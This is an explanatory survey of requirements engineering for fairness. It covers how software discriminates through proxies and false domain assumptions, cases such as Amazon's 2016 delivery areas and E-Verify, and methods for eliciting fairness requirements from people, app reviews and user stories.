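# Requirements engineering for fairness: writing protection against discrimination into software requirements

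## What a software requirement is and how software discriminates

Requirements engineering is the part of software development that establishes what a system must do and for whom. It produces written requirements that people can later use to judge the finished system. Engineers have traditionally used it to make software correct, fast and secure. More recently, researchers have asked whether it can also protect people against discrimination, because software now helps decide who gets a loan, a job interview, extra medical care or early release from prison. A bank that does not want its lending software to disadvantage an ethnic group has to turn that aim into a requirement that a programmer can implement and a tester can check.

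### Requirements, specifications and facts about the world

In the 1990s, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson of AT&T Bell Laboratories argued that a software requirement should describe the world, although in everyday talk the term means a description of the software. Their scheme, which Zave says reached its mature form in the 1997 paper *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, separates three kinds of statement. A requirement states something stakeholders want to be true of the world once the system is in use. A stakeholder is any person or organisation that stands to gain or lose from the system, including people who never use it. A domain property states a fact about the world that holds whatever the software does. A specification states what the software itself must do. Together, the specification and the domain properties must guarantee the requirement.

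Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, show the relation at work on the turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, which they write as a rule about counts: at any moment, entries must not exceed coins. The software cannot enforce this directly. It receives a signal when somebody inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier, but no signal tells it that a visitor has walked in. Facts about the turnstile close the gap. Each entry needs its own push, and nobody can push a locked barrier. So if the software locks the barrier whenever pushes have caught up with coins, and does so before the next visitor can push, it follows that

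entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins.

Entries never exceed pushes, which is a domain property. The software, with the help of the lock, keeps pushes from exceeding coins. If the barrier wears out and two people can squeeze through on one push, the zoo will lose money even though the software still meets its specification.

Lending software has the same structure. Suppose a bank requires that applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their ethnicity. The software cannot observe who would repay, so it uses each applicant's income, years in their present job and borrowing record. Its specification might be to approve every applicant whose score, computed from those items, exceeds a threshold. Software that meets this specification satisfies the requirement only if a domain property also holds, which is that the items predict repayment equally well in every ethnic group. Now suppose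 that one group includes many recent immigrants who have always paid their bills but have never borrowed from a domestic bank. The property is then false, and the software refuses people who would have repaid. A tester who compares the program with its specification would not detect the problem.

The programmer is unlikely to notice a false belief about the machine's surroundings either. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) describes a specification as giving the programmer enough to build the machine without knowing anything more about its surroundings. This division of labour is sensible, but it means that the programmer has no need to read the part of the documentation that contains the false belief.

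Such failures happen in practice. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 study of an algorithm that many American hospitals used to predict which patients needed extra care. The algorithm used the cost of a patient's health care as a measure of medical need, so it underestimated how ill patients of African descent were relative to equally sick patients of European descent. The software may have estimated costs accurately, but the domain property that cost reflects need equally for both groups did not hold.

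### How engineers arrive at requirements

Requirements engineers can uncover such assumptions through a few activities, which they repeat as their understanding improves. Elicitation means finding out what stakeholders need and the conditions in which the system will operate. Engineers interview people, run workshops, observe work and read existing documents. Modelling means writing the results down precisely enough to reason about them. One common form is the goal model, a diagram that breaks a broad goal into smaller ones until engineers can assign each to a person or to software. For example, a bank might divide the goal of lending fairly into scoring applicants, which it assigns to software, and reconsidering disputed refusals, which it assigns to a loan officer. The diagram also shows which domain properties each step relies on and which goals conflict.

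Verification is checking that a system meets its written requirements, while validation is checking that those requirements express what stakeholders need. The imaginary lending program above does what its specification demands, so verification would not expose the problem. Validation could have exposed it if someone who knew how recent immigrants pay their bills had read the list of domain properties and objected to one of them.

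Engineers also distinguish functional requirements, which concern the services a system provides (an applicant can apply online), from quality or "non-functional" requirements, which concern how well it provides them (the page loads within a second, and strangers cannot read the application). They usually class fairness as a quality requirement. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) examines 45 literature reviews from software engineering and finds that all of them define fairness as the absence of discrimination in the distribution of results. Nineteen also treat it as a formal property of the system. The 25 works from the humanities and social sciences that the paper uses for comparison treat fairness as a matter of historical inequality and power, and the paper's question about metrics did not apply to them.

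Classifying fairness as a quality is useful because engineers already know how to specify and track qualities such as security. But fairness fits this category awkwardly. Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* that a system can pass the standard tests and appear to work while producing unjust outcomes for particular groups. This is partly because many fairness properties are aggregates over many runs of the program, as Brun and Meliou (2018) observe in *Software Fairness*. A single refused loan therefore reveals very little about fairness, whereas one wrong output is enough to show that a calculation is faulty.

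### Direct and indirect discrimination

A protected characteristic is an attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, on which law or policy forbids unequal treatment. Some exceptions are lawful, depending on the jurisdiction and the kind of decision. Ramadan and colleagues give the example that an authority may exclude blind applicants from driving tests.

Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as when a scoring rule deducts points from women. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule disadvantages a protected group without mentioning it. The US legal term is disparate impact. Removing the field for sex or ethnicity from the data does little against indirect discrimination, because the remaining data usually contain proxies. A proxy is data so correlated with a protected characteristic that using it can have the same effect as using the characteristic.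 For example, if young people tend to be healthier than old people, health status is a proxy for age.

Some proxies exist because of how society is arranged, while others arise inside the software. Ramadan and colleagues describe a bank in which one AI component checks the identity of new customers and estimates the risk of money laundering. It uses nationality and place of birth, which regulation justifies. It then passes the risk score to another component that sets the customer's credit line. The credit component never receives the customer's nationality, but it relies on a score partly based on nationality. An engineer who examined either component alone could easily miss the connection.

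### Amazon's delivery areas in 2016

The standard example of indirect discrimination in this literature is Amazon's free same-day delivery. Amazon began offering it to members of Prime, its subscription service, in 2015 and extended it to 27 metropolitan areas within eleven months. On 21 April 2016 the Bloomberg reporters David Ingold and Spencer Soper published an article comparing the delivery areas with census data, reprinted in the Congressional Record's *The Disparate Implementation of Amazon.com's Prime Free Same-Day Delivery* (2016). Coverage was broad in most of the cities, but in six it left out predominantly black ZIP codes to varying degrees. In four of those six (Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington), black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live where the service was available. In Boston, Amazon left out three ZIP codes covering Roxbury, where about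 59 per cent of residents were black, but served the neighbourhoods on every side of it.

Craig Berman, Amazon's vice president for global communications, said of the choice of areas: "Demographics play no role in it. Zero." Ingold and Soper found no evidence to the contrary. The company said it had started with ZIP codes where many Prime members lived, and had also considered the distance to a warehouse and whether a courier would serve the area. None of these criteria is race, but the number of Prime members could act as a proxy for it, because Prime households tended to be wealthier and, in some cities, most members lived in predominantly white districts.

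It is hard to tell how much of the pattern this explains, because Amazon would not disclose its method. Income cannot fully explain it, since some areas without the service had household incomes as high as areas with it. Distance apparently cannot either. Berman said that Chicago's South Side was too far from a warehouse in Wisconsin, yet Amazon delivered to Oak Lawn, a mostly white suburb eight miles further south. But Berman could point to Los Angeles, where black and Hispanic districts had the service and mostly white Malibu did not. The disparity appeared where Amazon was choosing among neighbourhoods; in several cities with near-complete coverage, black residents were more likely than white residents to have the service.

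Later papers by Brun and Meliou and by Ramadan and colleagues simplify the case by saying that Amazon's software excluded the neighbourhoods. Ingold and Soper describe the company drawing up maps from data, but their article does not establish how much of the choice a program made. The lesson about proxies still holds, because a rule based on membership counts and distances has the same effect whether a program or a planner applies it.

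On 6 May, Amazon promised to serve every ZIP code in the 27 cities, as Fortune's *Amazon Bows To Pressure To Bring Same-Day Deliveries To Poor Areas* (2016) reported. It also said, in a statement quoted by Digital Commerce 360, that it would not launch the service in a new region until it had a carrier for every ZIP code there. This amounts to a new requirement. It does not mention race either, but anyone with a map can check it, and it removes the choice among neighbourhoods that had produced the disparity. The dispute returned in December 2024, when the attorney general of the District of Columbia sued Amazon over fast delivery to predominantly black neighbourhoods, according to The Hub News' *Amazon Faces Lawsuit Alleging Halted Fast Delivery to Predominantly Black Neighborhoods*. This time the case relied on consumer protection law and accused the company of deceiving customers.

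### What a fairness requirement is

A fairness requirement states how a system must treat people or groups so as not to discriminate. As a requirement in Zave and Jackson's sense, it concerns outcomes in the world, such as who receives loans or deliveries. "The program must not read the ethnicity field" is therefore a specification. It would satisfy a fairness requirement about outcomes only if no other field were a proxy for ethnicity, and that domain property is often false. For this reason, Berman and Amazon's critics were partly discussing different things, since he described what went into the calculation while they described who went without the service.

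Published definitions of a fairness requirement emphasise different things. *On Adaptive Fairness in Software Systems* (Farahani, Pasquale and colleagues, 2021) defines fairness requirements as ones that engineers gather from different stakeholders so that a system behaves in ways those stakeholders perceive as fair. In its example, an online supermarket during a pandemic starts with the requirement that all shoppers have equal access to goods. When queues grow, it adds a requirement that elderly shoppers take priority between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m. on working days. The new rule is meant to be fair, but it favours people by age, and a younger shopper might well call it discrimination. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, 2025) says that a fairness requirement must be explicit, specific to its context and verifiable,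 so a bare instruction to treat applicants fairly would not qualify. The two definitions are compatible but hard to satisfy together, because people's perceptions of fairness are often vague and contradictory, and a verifiable statement cannot be. Several competing mathematical definitions of fairness are meant to turn those perceptions into verifiable statements.

An older line of research uses almost the same words for a different problem, dividing a development budget fairly among paying clients. *“Fairness Analysis” in Requirements Assignments*, by Finkelstein, Harman and colleagues, considers a manufacturer whose customers want different features in the next version of a product. It uses Motorola data on 35 possible requirements for handheld devices, with four mobile phone operators as the customers. One of its measures counts the requirements that each customer gets. An algorithm searches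 for selections that make the average count high and its standard deviation across customers low. On the Motorola data, selections that satisfied more requirements on average also distributed them less evenly. A selection could be perfectly fair to all four operators and still produce a phone that worked badly for people with dark skin or poor eyesight.

### The missing requirement

Farahani and colleagues argue that discrimination by software often starts before the biased data or flawed algorithm usually blamed for it, when nobody states a fairness requirement and so nobody designs for fairness or checks it. Ramadan and colleagues agree, and say the root cause is that fairness is left out of systematic design. Brun and Meliou make the more modest claim that bias can come from data, but also from incomplete requirements, poor design, programming errors and unplanned interactions between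 components.

The evidence for "often" is thin. Farahani and colleagues and Ramadan and colleagues argue from examples and do not count cases. Nguyen and colleagues, who repeat the claim, selected 65 blog posts, reports and technical articles from 400 search results and extracted 231 passages on why AI systems violate fairness requirements. Frequent causes in these passages included unrepresentative data, the design of algorithms and models, human judgement, and gaps in evaluation and transparency. Missing requirements were not among them, but this is weak evidence against the claim, because a search for violated requirements was never likely to find many cases where nobody had set one.

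A missing requirement and biased data seem more likely to work together than to be competing explanations. Brun and Meliou mention E-Verify, a US government system that employers use to check whether new staff may legally work. Because errors were more common in the Department of Homeland Security's records than in the Social Security Administration's, the system's rejection rate was 30 times higher for naturalised citizens than for citizens by birth, and 50 times higher for legal nonimmigrants. A requirement limiting the gap in wrongful rejections would not have corrected the records, but it would have made a gap of that size a defect that somebody had to measure and then either repair or defend.

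Amazon's delivery areas fit the claim better than E-Verify does. The membership counts and distances may have been accurate, and giving priority to areas with many paying members is a reasonable way to control costs. Berman described the goal as serving as many people as possible. A company can succeed at that goal even if the people it leaves out are disproportionately black, because the goal concerns only how many people are served. It is unknown whether Amazon had an internal rule about who was left out, but nothing its spokesmen said in 2016 suggests one.

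## The proposal that requirements engineering should serve society

Engineers usually take requirements from the people who will pay for the software or use it. People who live outside a delivery area, or whose loan applications a program will score, rarely have any part in the project. In 2017 Ruhe, Nayebi and Ebert argued that the discipline should serve such people too. In *The Vision: Requirements Engineering in Society*, a short paper for the 25th anniversary of the field's international conference, they wrote that engineers have a responsibility to improve the quality of life in society and should not confine themselves to business problems.

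### The general public as a source of requirements

Ruhe and colleagues see requirements engineering as a series of decisions, and they ask what engineers decide, how they decide it and who takes part. The decisions are still largely about which features to build, but ideas for features can now come from tweets, forums and app-store reviews by people who have never met the developers. Ruhe and colleagues think engineers should rely less on intuition and more on evidence, including data from phones and other devices about people's circumstances. They also hope that crowdsourcing and social media will open the process to an almost unlimited number of people.

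The main example concerns the wildfire at Fort McMurray in Canada. Nayebi, Ruhe and others had developed a method called MAPFEAT, which searches app stores for features that would meet the needs people express on Twitter. Existing wildfire apps covered only 15 per cent of the essential features the public asked for.

This striking gap suggests that the apps' developers had a poor idea of what people in a fire want. But the figure reflects only the needs of people who tweeted. Suppose that 1,000 residents post requests during a fire and ten of them are deaf. If engineers rank features by how often people ask for them, a visual alarm will come far below a traffic map, even though the ten may depend on the alarm. The ranking also leaves out people who post nothing. Ruhe and colleagues recommend studying social media to learn what older people need, and mention that 56 per cent of internet users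 over 65 use Facebook. By that figure, the method would miss the other 44 per cent, as well as everyone over 65 who is offline.

The developer chooses which requests count as essential and which to build first, so people do not take part in these decisions just because their tweets end up in a data set.

Counting demand can itself produce the disparity, as it did with Amazon's same-day delivery. The number of Prime members in a ZIP code is a fairly direct measure of what customers want, and Amazon would probably have chosen the same neighbourhoods if it had collected more data of this kind.

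Ruhe and colleagues discuss innovation, safety-critical systems, health in an ageing society, smart cities and collaboration, but never mention fairness or discrimination. An engineer could follow their advice closely, consult all of a city's residents, and still write no requirement about how the software treats ethnic minorities.

### Equality as a reusable pattern

In *Engineering Requirements for Social Sustainability*, Maryam Al Hinai and Ruzanna Chitchyan (2016) choose a value and work out what software must do to support it. They propose "value patterns", reusable templates for values such as equity, security and education. They argue that such values stay fairly stable across communities even where customs differ, so engineers need not start again with every project.

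Their pattern for equality has three parts. Stakeholder variability covers how people differ, such as in age, gender or literacy. Fairness concerns whose goals the system will serve, and directs attention to people with little influence. Equality of access means that everyone can complete a given task. The engineer applies these parts by filling in a table, answering questions about how the members of each stakeholder group differ, what each of them would need in order to use the service, and whether the project has properly considered their goals. If some users have poor eyesight, for example, the answers may lead to a requirement for large text or a voice interface.

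Chitchyan and Al Hinai (2015), in *Building Social Sustainability into Software*, tried an early version on Health Watcher, a system for handling health complaints from the public. Some of the resulting requirements are unsurprising: the system must run on phones and public kiosks as well as desktop computers, and present information as audio and video as well as text. Others concern how people treat one another. An officer must review every complaint, and an organisation that is the subject of a complaint must be able to read it and respond.

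The pattern has had one small trial. In *Evaluating Equality Requirements for Software Systems*, Al Hinai and Chitchyan (2018) asked eleven requirements engineers and analysts to find equality requirements for a smart garden, chosen because it seems to have nothing to do with equality. The six who had the template mentioned stakeholders 132 times and differences between people 84 times, compared with 39 and 58 times for the five who did not. One participant without the template saw no connection between equality and a garden until she read the template in the interview afterwards.

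These numbers somewhat overstate the template's benefit, because it tells people to list stakeholders and the researchers counted mentions, including repeated ones. However, only the group without the template produced a category of indirect stakeholders, such as society at large. The template seems to make engineers more thorough about users and job roles, but shows little sign of drawing their attention to people who never use the software.

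Software users do not give such people much priority either. Al Hinai and Chitchyan (2019) surveyed 155 users for *Equality Requirements for Software Systems*, about 70 per cent of whom had a master's degree or a doctorate. About 82 per cent rated a multilingual interface as relevant or very relevant to equality, but only 59 per cent said the same of considering the goals of indirect stakeholders, which ranked near the bottom of the list. The respondents also disagreed about what equality in software means. About 38 per cent wanted software to serve the goals that each group of users ranks highest, 32 per cent wanted the same functions for everyone, and 28 per cent wanted the most usable interface.

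This split makes it harder to treat equality as a stable value. In her doctoral thesis, Al Hinai (2019) concludes that generic social requirements can work in every country and culture once engineers adapt them to the context. Adapting them may take most of the effort, because an online shop that treats all customers identically and one that gives disabled customers extra help can both claim to follow the equality pattern, yet they need different software.

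The pattern also offers limited protection against discrimination. Most of the requirements it has produced so far concern people's ability to use software, whereas a loan applicant also needs protection from what the software decides. An engineer using the pattern at a bank would readily think to translate the application form for recent immigrants, but would need some other prompt to ask whether the credit score underestimates their creditworthiness.

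### Ethics as part of the engineering process

*A Roadmap for Ethics-Aware Software Engineering* (Aydemir and Dalpiaz, 2018) proposes a process for building stakeholders' own values into software, rather than prescribing a value. Suppose a customer requires a system to be gender neutral. A specialist specifies which parts of the system this affects and how each should behave. Programmers then implement the specification, ideally without dropping it under deadline pressure. Verification and validation follow, and the last step might produce a certificate stating how well the software matches the stakeholders' values and explaining any deviations.

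In 2018 the proposal was largely a research programme. Aydemir and Dalpiaz had yet to create the catalogue of ethical issues, the language for writing ethics requirements and the acceptance tests that their process needs. They also acknowledge that nobody will state a requirement about an issue, such as engineers' accountability for algorithmic bias, if the public attaches no value to it. So a minority whose problem is unfamiliar to everyone else is no better off than it was with the wildfire tweets.

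Brun and Meliou name fairness as a value and want engineers to treat it as they treat security. A product is rarely secure if the team ignores security until the system is built. Under their proposal, a team would elicit fairness requirements at the start, design for them, test the software against them, and test again whenever a change to the code or data might introduce discrimination.

The comparison with security helps engineers decide when to work on fairness, but it is less helpful for deciding what to write in the requirements. A bank and its customers agree that thieves should not read account records, but they may well disagree about what makes lending fair. Brun and Meliou recognise this difficulty and call for a catalogue of fairness definitions, with guidance on what engineers should ask clients. But the client is the bank, and loan applicants may want a different definition.

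Bashar Nuseibeh takes a more pessimistic view of stakeholders in *Requirements We Live By*, his opening keynote at the field's 2019 conference in South Korea (Nuseibeh, 2019). He regrets that the research roadmap he published with Steve Easterbrook in 2000 missed how the world was changing. Stakeholders now hold many ethical and social values, he says, "not all of which are wholesome", and many of which are subversive or malicious. This is a problem for any method that only collects people's values and builds them into software.

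He also questions the separation of the world from the machine, on which Zave and Jackson built their account of requirements. He accepts the distinction between a problem and its solution, but observes that people think about ways of working and living and seldom about systems. Lero, the Irish software research centre, described his vision as one in which software requirements are deeply intertwined with how people want to live. The separation still seems worth keeping for fairness, because it lets an engineer notice that a program can follow its specification exactly and still refuse loans to people who would have repaid them.

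Digital humanism, a movement to have human values guide technology, has since brought several of these ideas together. Software engineers who support it want developers to include values in goal models alongside ordinary functions. In the pandemic supermarket example, such a model would show priority for vulnerable shoppers and an equal purchase limit for everyone as two options. Showing both makes it harder to overlook that the supermarket, the government and the public may each have a view on which to choose.

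### People affected but not involved

Ordinary practice puts influential stakeholders ahead of society at large. *Requirements: The Key to Sustainability* (Becker, Betz, Chitchyan and colleagues, 2015) describes a typical project to build purchasing software, based on a real case. The project leader ranks stakeholders by influence and concentrates on those who can "stop the show", even though the software may also affect people who lack that power.

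In *Critical Requirements Engineering in Practice*, Duboc, McCord and colleagues (2019) try to correct this with critical systems heuristics, a set of twelve questions from the work of Werner Ulrich. The questions concern the system's boundary, the judgement about which people, purposes and facts count as part of the problem. The engineer answers each one for how things are and again for how they ought to be.

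| Subject | Questions, in simplified form |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Who benefits? What is the purpose? What counts as improvement? |
| Control | Who decides? What resources do they control? What lies outside their control? |
| Knowledge | Who supplies expertise? What expertise does the system need? What would assure its success? |
| Legitimacy | Who speaks for people whom the system harms but does not involve? What freedom do those people have to express their own worldview? How can people reconcile conflicting worldviews? |

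The team applied the questions to HomeSound, a Spanish project to place acoustic sensors in the homes of frail elderly people and detect sounds that might indicate an accident or a change in routine. A requirements engineer recorded the answers in an "ideal map" and revised it five times.

In the first map, elderly people were the beneficiaries and the purpose was to make them more independent. Its measures of success included the number of years they went on living alone and a fall in distressed calls to carers. On reflection, the team decided that this probably represented the views of the people building the system. A social worker and a psychologist then told them that the sensors would provide security rather than independence, and that the number of calls could not guarantee success. A person might stop calling because they were no longer able to. A philosopher suggested that the system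 might reduce elderly people's autonomy, since they should have the right to decide when to get help. A security specialist doubted that microphones in the home were the right solution.

As a result, the team made autonomy a primary aim in the requirements and tried to balance safety against self-determination. When they transferred the map to a standard requirements template, they concluded that keeping people at home longer and relieving the social security budget were unrealistic aims for a sensor system.

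The exercise clearly added something, because the developers had not raised these issues before. The twelve questions are harder to credit, since many of the discoveries came from interviews with four outside experts, and a conventional project with the same interviews might have made them too. A more serious problem is that the team had not yet added the views of elderly people themselves when it published. It had used the method to identify who lacked a voice, but was still relying on professionals to speak for them.

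### What authority engineers have

Someone who accepts all these criticisms of ordinary practice can still doubt that engineers should settle social questions. Nobody elected them, and their employers can overrule them. Duboc and colleagues note that engineers typically have no grounding in social science, policy or ethics, and that they work to tight deadlines. Technical experts also risk supplanting politics. StatsChat's *Quantifying fairness* (2018), a post on a New Zealand statistics blog, quotes a warning to statisticians about this, from an essay which holds that differences over fairness cannot be resolved without trade-offs. An engineer who picks a formula for fair lending has taken a side in such a dispute, and few people outside the project will realise there was a choice.

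Duboc and colleagues reply that engineers cannot stay out of social questions, because they already influence whom a project consults and what counts as success. In their view, declining to think about the consequences is not an ethical option. This seems right, and the power engineers have over social questions is a reason to make them explain their choices, but it doesn't follow that they are entitled to the final say.

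Aydemir and Dalpiaz claim no such entitlement. They use "right" behaviour to mean behaviour that complies with a stakeholder's preferences, and they hope that regulators will eventually turn widely shared preferences into rules. But on a website for renting rooms, some hosts might want to filter out guests of a particular ethnicity. The hosts are stakeholders, so this counts as a stakeholder preference, and the guests have the opposite one. Aydemir and Dalpiaz's process would detect the conflict and pass it on to negotiation or trade-off analysis, but it would not mark the guests' claim as non-negotiable.

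Existing law can fill this gap. Many legislatures have forbidden businesses to act on certain preferences, so an engineer who refuses to build the filter relies on their authority rather than on a personal opinion. This makes discrimination an easier case for the vision than most social values. But a ban on discrimination does not help the HomeSound team decide how much privacy an elderly person should give up for safety, and it may not help a bank choose among several measures of fairness.

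For such questions, the digital humanists recommend that stakeholders, philosophers, lawyers and social scientists deliberate together and that engineers write down the outcome. A decision made this way would have more legitimacy than one made by an engineer alone. But someone has to choose the participants, pay for their time and decide what happens if they disagree, and in a commercial project that is likely to be the client. Nuseibeh adds that good requirements work may end with no software, but an engineer can usually only recommend that outcome. Engineers can at least record, without anyone's permission, whose values a requirement follows, who objected and who approved it, so that people later harmed by the decision can find out whom to challenge.

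## Finding fairness concerns among people, documents and workflows

A record of who objected to a requirement includes only the objections people raised. Engineers look for fairness concerns in four main sources: the people a system will affect, complaints about existing software, requirements a team has already written, and the steps an organisation follows to reach a decision.

### Interviews, workshops and questionnaires

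Elicitation from people starts with a list of stakeholders and a rough description of the system. In an interview, the engineer asks one person how things work now and what has gone wrong. In a workshop, people with different roles discuss the same questions and can contradict one another. Participatory design, which grew out of work with Scandinavian trade unions in the 1970s, lets people the system will affect help design it, for instance by sketching screens or deciding what to leave to a human. These methods should produce concerns tied to real incidents. A recent immigrant's account of how a lender refused her despite ten years of paid bills is much more useful to a bank's engineer than general agreement that lending should be fair.

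Interviewers often bring prompts, because a general question about ethics tends to get a general answer. ECCOLA, a deck of 21 cards on AI ethics, gives a reason to care about each topic, some recommended actions and an example. Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI based Systems*, used twelve of the cards in interviews about two systems. A 30-minute interview about a filter for fake product reviews in Arabic produced eight ethics requirements, and a 35-minute interview about an app that translates Saudi Sign Language produced thirteen. That is a lot for about an hour of interviewing, but both interviewees were researchers who had helped develop the system in question. The study included no interviews with deaf users of the app or with shoppers whose genuine reviews the filter might delete.

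Questionnaires can reach people who don't have time for a workshop. *Fairness trade-offs in hiring* (2026) reports a survey in which 51 people responded to twelve statements about hiring that the researchers had matched to six formal definitions of fairness. Respondents broadly supported keeping sensitive attributes such as sex out of the decision and also supported equal error rates across groups. They disagreed about whether groups should succeed at equal rates when one contains a larger share of qualified candidates.

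The two popular answers are harder to combine than they seem. An employer can compare error rates for men and women only if someone records each person's gender, and withholding that record from the software does not remove proxies for gender from the data. Someone filling in a questionnaire is unlikely to discover this, but a workshop participant might hear it from another participant. A survey is therefore a reasonable way to learn which definitions of fairness appeal to people, but the engineer still has to explain the consequences and ask again.

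Workshop methods designed for fairness are still at an early stage. *Fairness First Design Thinking for Software Architecture* (2026) presents one based on design thinking, which starts from users' problems and moves quickly to prototypes. Graduate students carried out all its steps as a course assignment, but this gives little evidence on whether the method would reach the people commercial projects leave out.

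The people a team fails to reach are often those with the most at stake. A bank has contact details for its customers and perhaps for applicants it refused, but none for people who expected a refusal and never applied. Others cannot take time off work, do not speak the language of the workshop, or doubt that anyone will listen. The HomeSound team consulted a social worker and a psychologist before hearing from elderly people. Teams may also not know whom they are missing. *Fairness Concerns in App Reviews* (Rezaei Nasab, Dashti and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research with 33 AI practitioners, who had difficulty identifying the relevant stakeholders and demographic groups when assessing fairness. Paying participants and recruiting through community organisations both help, but the client has to fund them.

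### Complaints in app reviews

People who would never attend a workshop may still complain in public. Rezaei Nasab and colleagues looked for such complaints in Google Play reviews of 108 popular Android apps that use AI. They had about 9.5 million reviews after discarding those that were very short or not in English.

They first searched for "fair", "discrimination" and "bias", and used software to suggest related words, which they cut to a list of 21. Then they labelled 2,605 reviews by hand, 1,132 of them as fairness reviews, and trained a classifier on these. Unlike a keyword search, the classifier can recognise a complaint that uses none of the 21 words, such as a request for Arabic. It picked out 91,974 fairness reviews, which a clustering program sorted into ten groups by similarity of wording. The researchers dropped two incoherent groups, read the 30 most typical reviews in each of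 the other eight (240 in total), and merged overlapping topics into six types of concern.

The abstract gives the classifier's precision, the share of the reviews it selects that concern fairness, as 94 per cent. That figure comes from the best of ten test runs, and the average was 85 per cent. The fairness reviews that the classifier missed are a more serious problem. As a check, Rezaei Nasab and colleagues read 400 reviews that it had accepted and 400 that it had rejected, and their scores imply that 18 of the rejected reviews were about fairness. The classifier rejected about a hundred times as many reviews as it accepted, so if the sample was typical, it missed roughly 420,000 fairness reviews, about five times as many as it correctly found. The paper reports that it found 95 per cent of fairness reviews, but that figure holds only for a collection in which accepted and rejected reviews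 are equally common.

The six types of concern also cover much more than discrimination. The researchers counted a review if the reviewer complained of different treatment because of a personal attribute or merely found a decision inconsistent, opaque or unreasonable.

| Concern | Typical complaint | Connection with discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Worse features on some devices | iPhone users have a dark mode and Android users do not | Usually none |
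| Language | The app does not support Urdu or Arabic | Plausible, because language can be a proxy for ethnicity |
| Treatment of users' videos and posts | A creator with 38,000 followers gets fewer than 200 views | None visible in the complaint |
| Gender and race | The app banned a user because of how they look | Direct, if true |
| Censorship and promotion | The app is intolerant of opposing political views | Possible where the law protects political opinion |
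| Advertising and subscriptions | A paying user still cannot skip songs freely | Usually none, though prices exclude poorer users |

So one type is clearly about discrimination, and two more might be. The most common complaints, about devices and users' own content, are mostly not about discrimination. An engineer who ranked the concerns by frequency would repeat the mistake of the wildfire study, where counting tweets favoured whatever most people wanted.

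The engineer also cannot rely on the names of the types, so somebody has to read the reviews and work out who is losing out. One user calls an app "very racist" because it would not accept their sexuality, which is a complaint about discrimination, but not about race. Another asks for dark mode on Android because the light screen hurts their eyes. The clustering program grouped this review under differences between devices, but it may well describe a barrier for people with an eye condition.

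Reviews also rarely raise fairness concerns about the decisions that matter most. Fairness reviews made up 0.39 per cent of the reviews of finance apps, compared with 1.76 per cent for communication apps. An Android user can look at a friend's iPhone and see which feature is missing, but someone refused a loan almost never sees anyone else's application. The lower share is therefore not evidence that finance apps treat people better.

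The study also examined developers' replies, which covered only 4,911 of the 92,000 reviews, about one in twenty. It identified six explanations in a random sample of 2,248 replies: copyright, the difficulty of building a feature, faults, outside constraints, cost, and user misunderstanding. For example, one developer told a user that the phone had caused the missing Gujarati characters, and another pointed out that its app did translate some Hausa.

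The paper calls these explanations root causes, but it is safer to treat them as public justifications. Many replies were stock apologies, and a company has little reason to admit in an app store that it never considered Urdu speakers. The replies are still useful for elicitation because they show what a requirement will conflict with. For example, "Support every language that a tenth of our users speak" will conflict with limits on development costs, and it is better to debate that before the release than after users leave bad reviews.

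### Sensitive features in user stories

Many teams write each requirement as a user story, a sentence that names a user, what the user wants to do, and why. A bank might write, "As a loan officer, I want to rank applicants by risk so that I can deal with the safest ones first." The format has no place for what the applicants want, because they are not the user.

Ferrara, Casillo and colleagues (2024) designed ReFAIR, a tool from the University of Salerno, to read a user story and recommend "sensitive features", meaning data such as age or race that could lead to unfair treatment in that setting. The tool works in three stages and is meant to prompt the team to think about these features.

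1. It converts the words of the story into a list of numbers that represents their meaning.
2. One classifier uses the numbers to predict the application domain, such as education or finance. Another predicts which machine-learning tasks the story may involve, such as sorting customers into clusters.
3. The tool looks up the sensitive features listed for that domain and for those tasks, and recommends the ones that appear in both lists.

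In the running example, a marketer wants to find customers with similar preferences and send them personalised messages. ReFAIR assigns the story to finance and marketing, predicts three possible tasks including clustering, and recommends activity, age, gender, geography, race and sex as sensitive features to consider.

The lists come from a catalogue of more than 250 datasets used in fairness research, covering 34 domains and 25 tasks. They therefore reflect the features researchers had data on, which may differ from those the law protects or those that matter to the people concerned. The six features recommended to the marketer do not include disability or religion. Taking only the overlap makes such omissions more likely, because it drops any feature missing from either list. The tool also leaves the engineer to account for law and local custom.

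Ferrara and colleagues could not find a large collection of real user stories for machine-learning systems, so they used ChatGPT to generate one. Each prompt named a machine-learning task or technique and asked for stories in particular domains. They removed about 3,000 unsuitable stories by hand, which left 12,401 across the 34 domains. They then asked 150 practitioners to judge a sample of 375, without telling them that ChatGPT had written the stories. The average scores for clarity, realism and usefulness were about four out of five or better.

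On these stories, ReFAIR achieved F1 scores of 97 per cent for the domain and 90 per cent for the tasks. (F1 is high only if a classifier finds most of the right answers and gives few wrong ones.) Its recommendations exactly matched the answer key for 11,969 stories.

These scores are less informative than they appear. ChatGPT was given a domain and a task and wrote a story to fit them, and ReFAIR then had to identify the domain and task from the story. This must often have been easy. The marketer's story, for example, contains the phrase "nearest neighbor search", the technique named in the prompt. The reference answers for the sensitive features also came from the same catalogue that ReFAIR consults. As Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge, once the tool has the right domain and tasks, its recommendation is correct by definition. If the catalogue wrongly omits disability from a domain, the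 tool omits it too, and its recommendation is still scored as correct.

The experiment shows that simple classifiers can sort tidy user stories by subject, and that their occasional errors seldom change the final list. Ferrara and colleagues tested the classifiers on stories held back from training, so memorization alone cannot explain the scores. But the test could not show whether the recommended features are the right ones, or whether engineers who see them write better requirements.

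In a smaller trial that was closer to real use, twenty machine-learning engineers wrote 119 requirements for problems such as classifying cancers from genetic data, and the researchers ran ReFAIR on them. They could not calculate scores because they had no agreed answers to compare against. They noticed that engineers who knew little about the domain wrote vaguer requirements, which the tool handled poorly. This is a problem because engineers who are new to a field have the most to gain from being told which features are sensitive there.

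### Language models as ethics advocates

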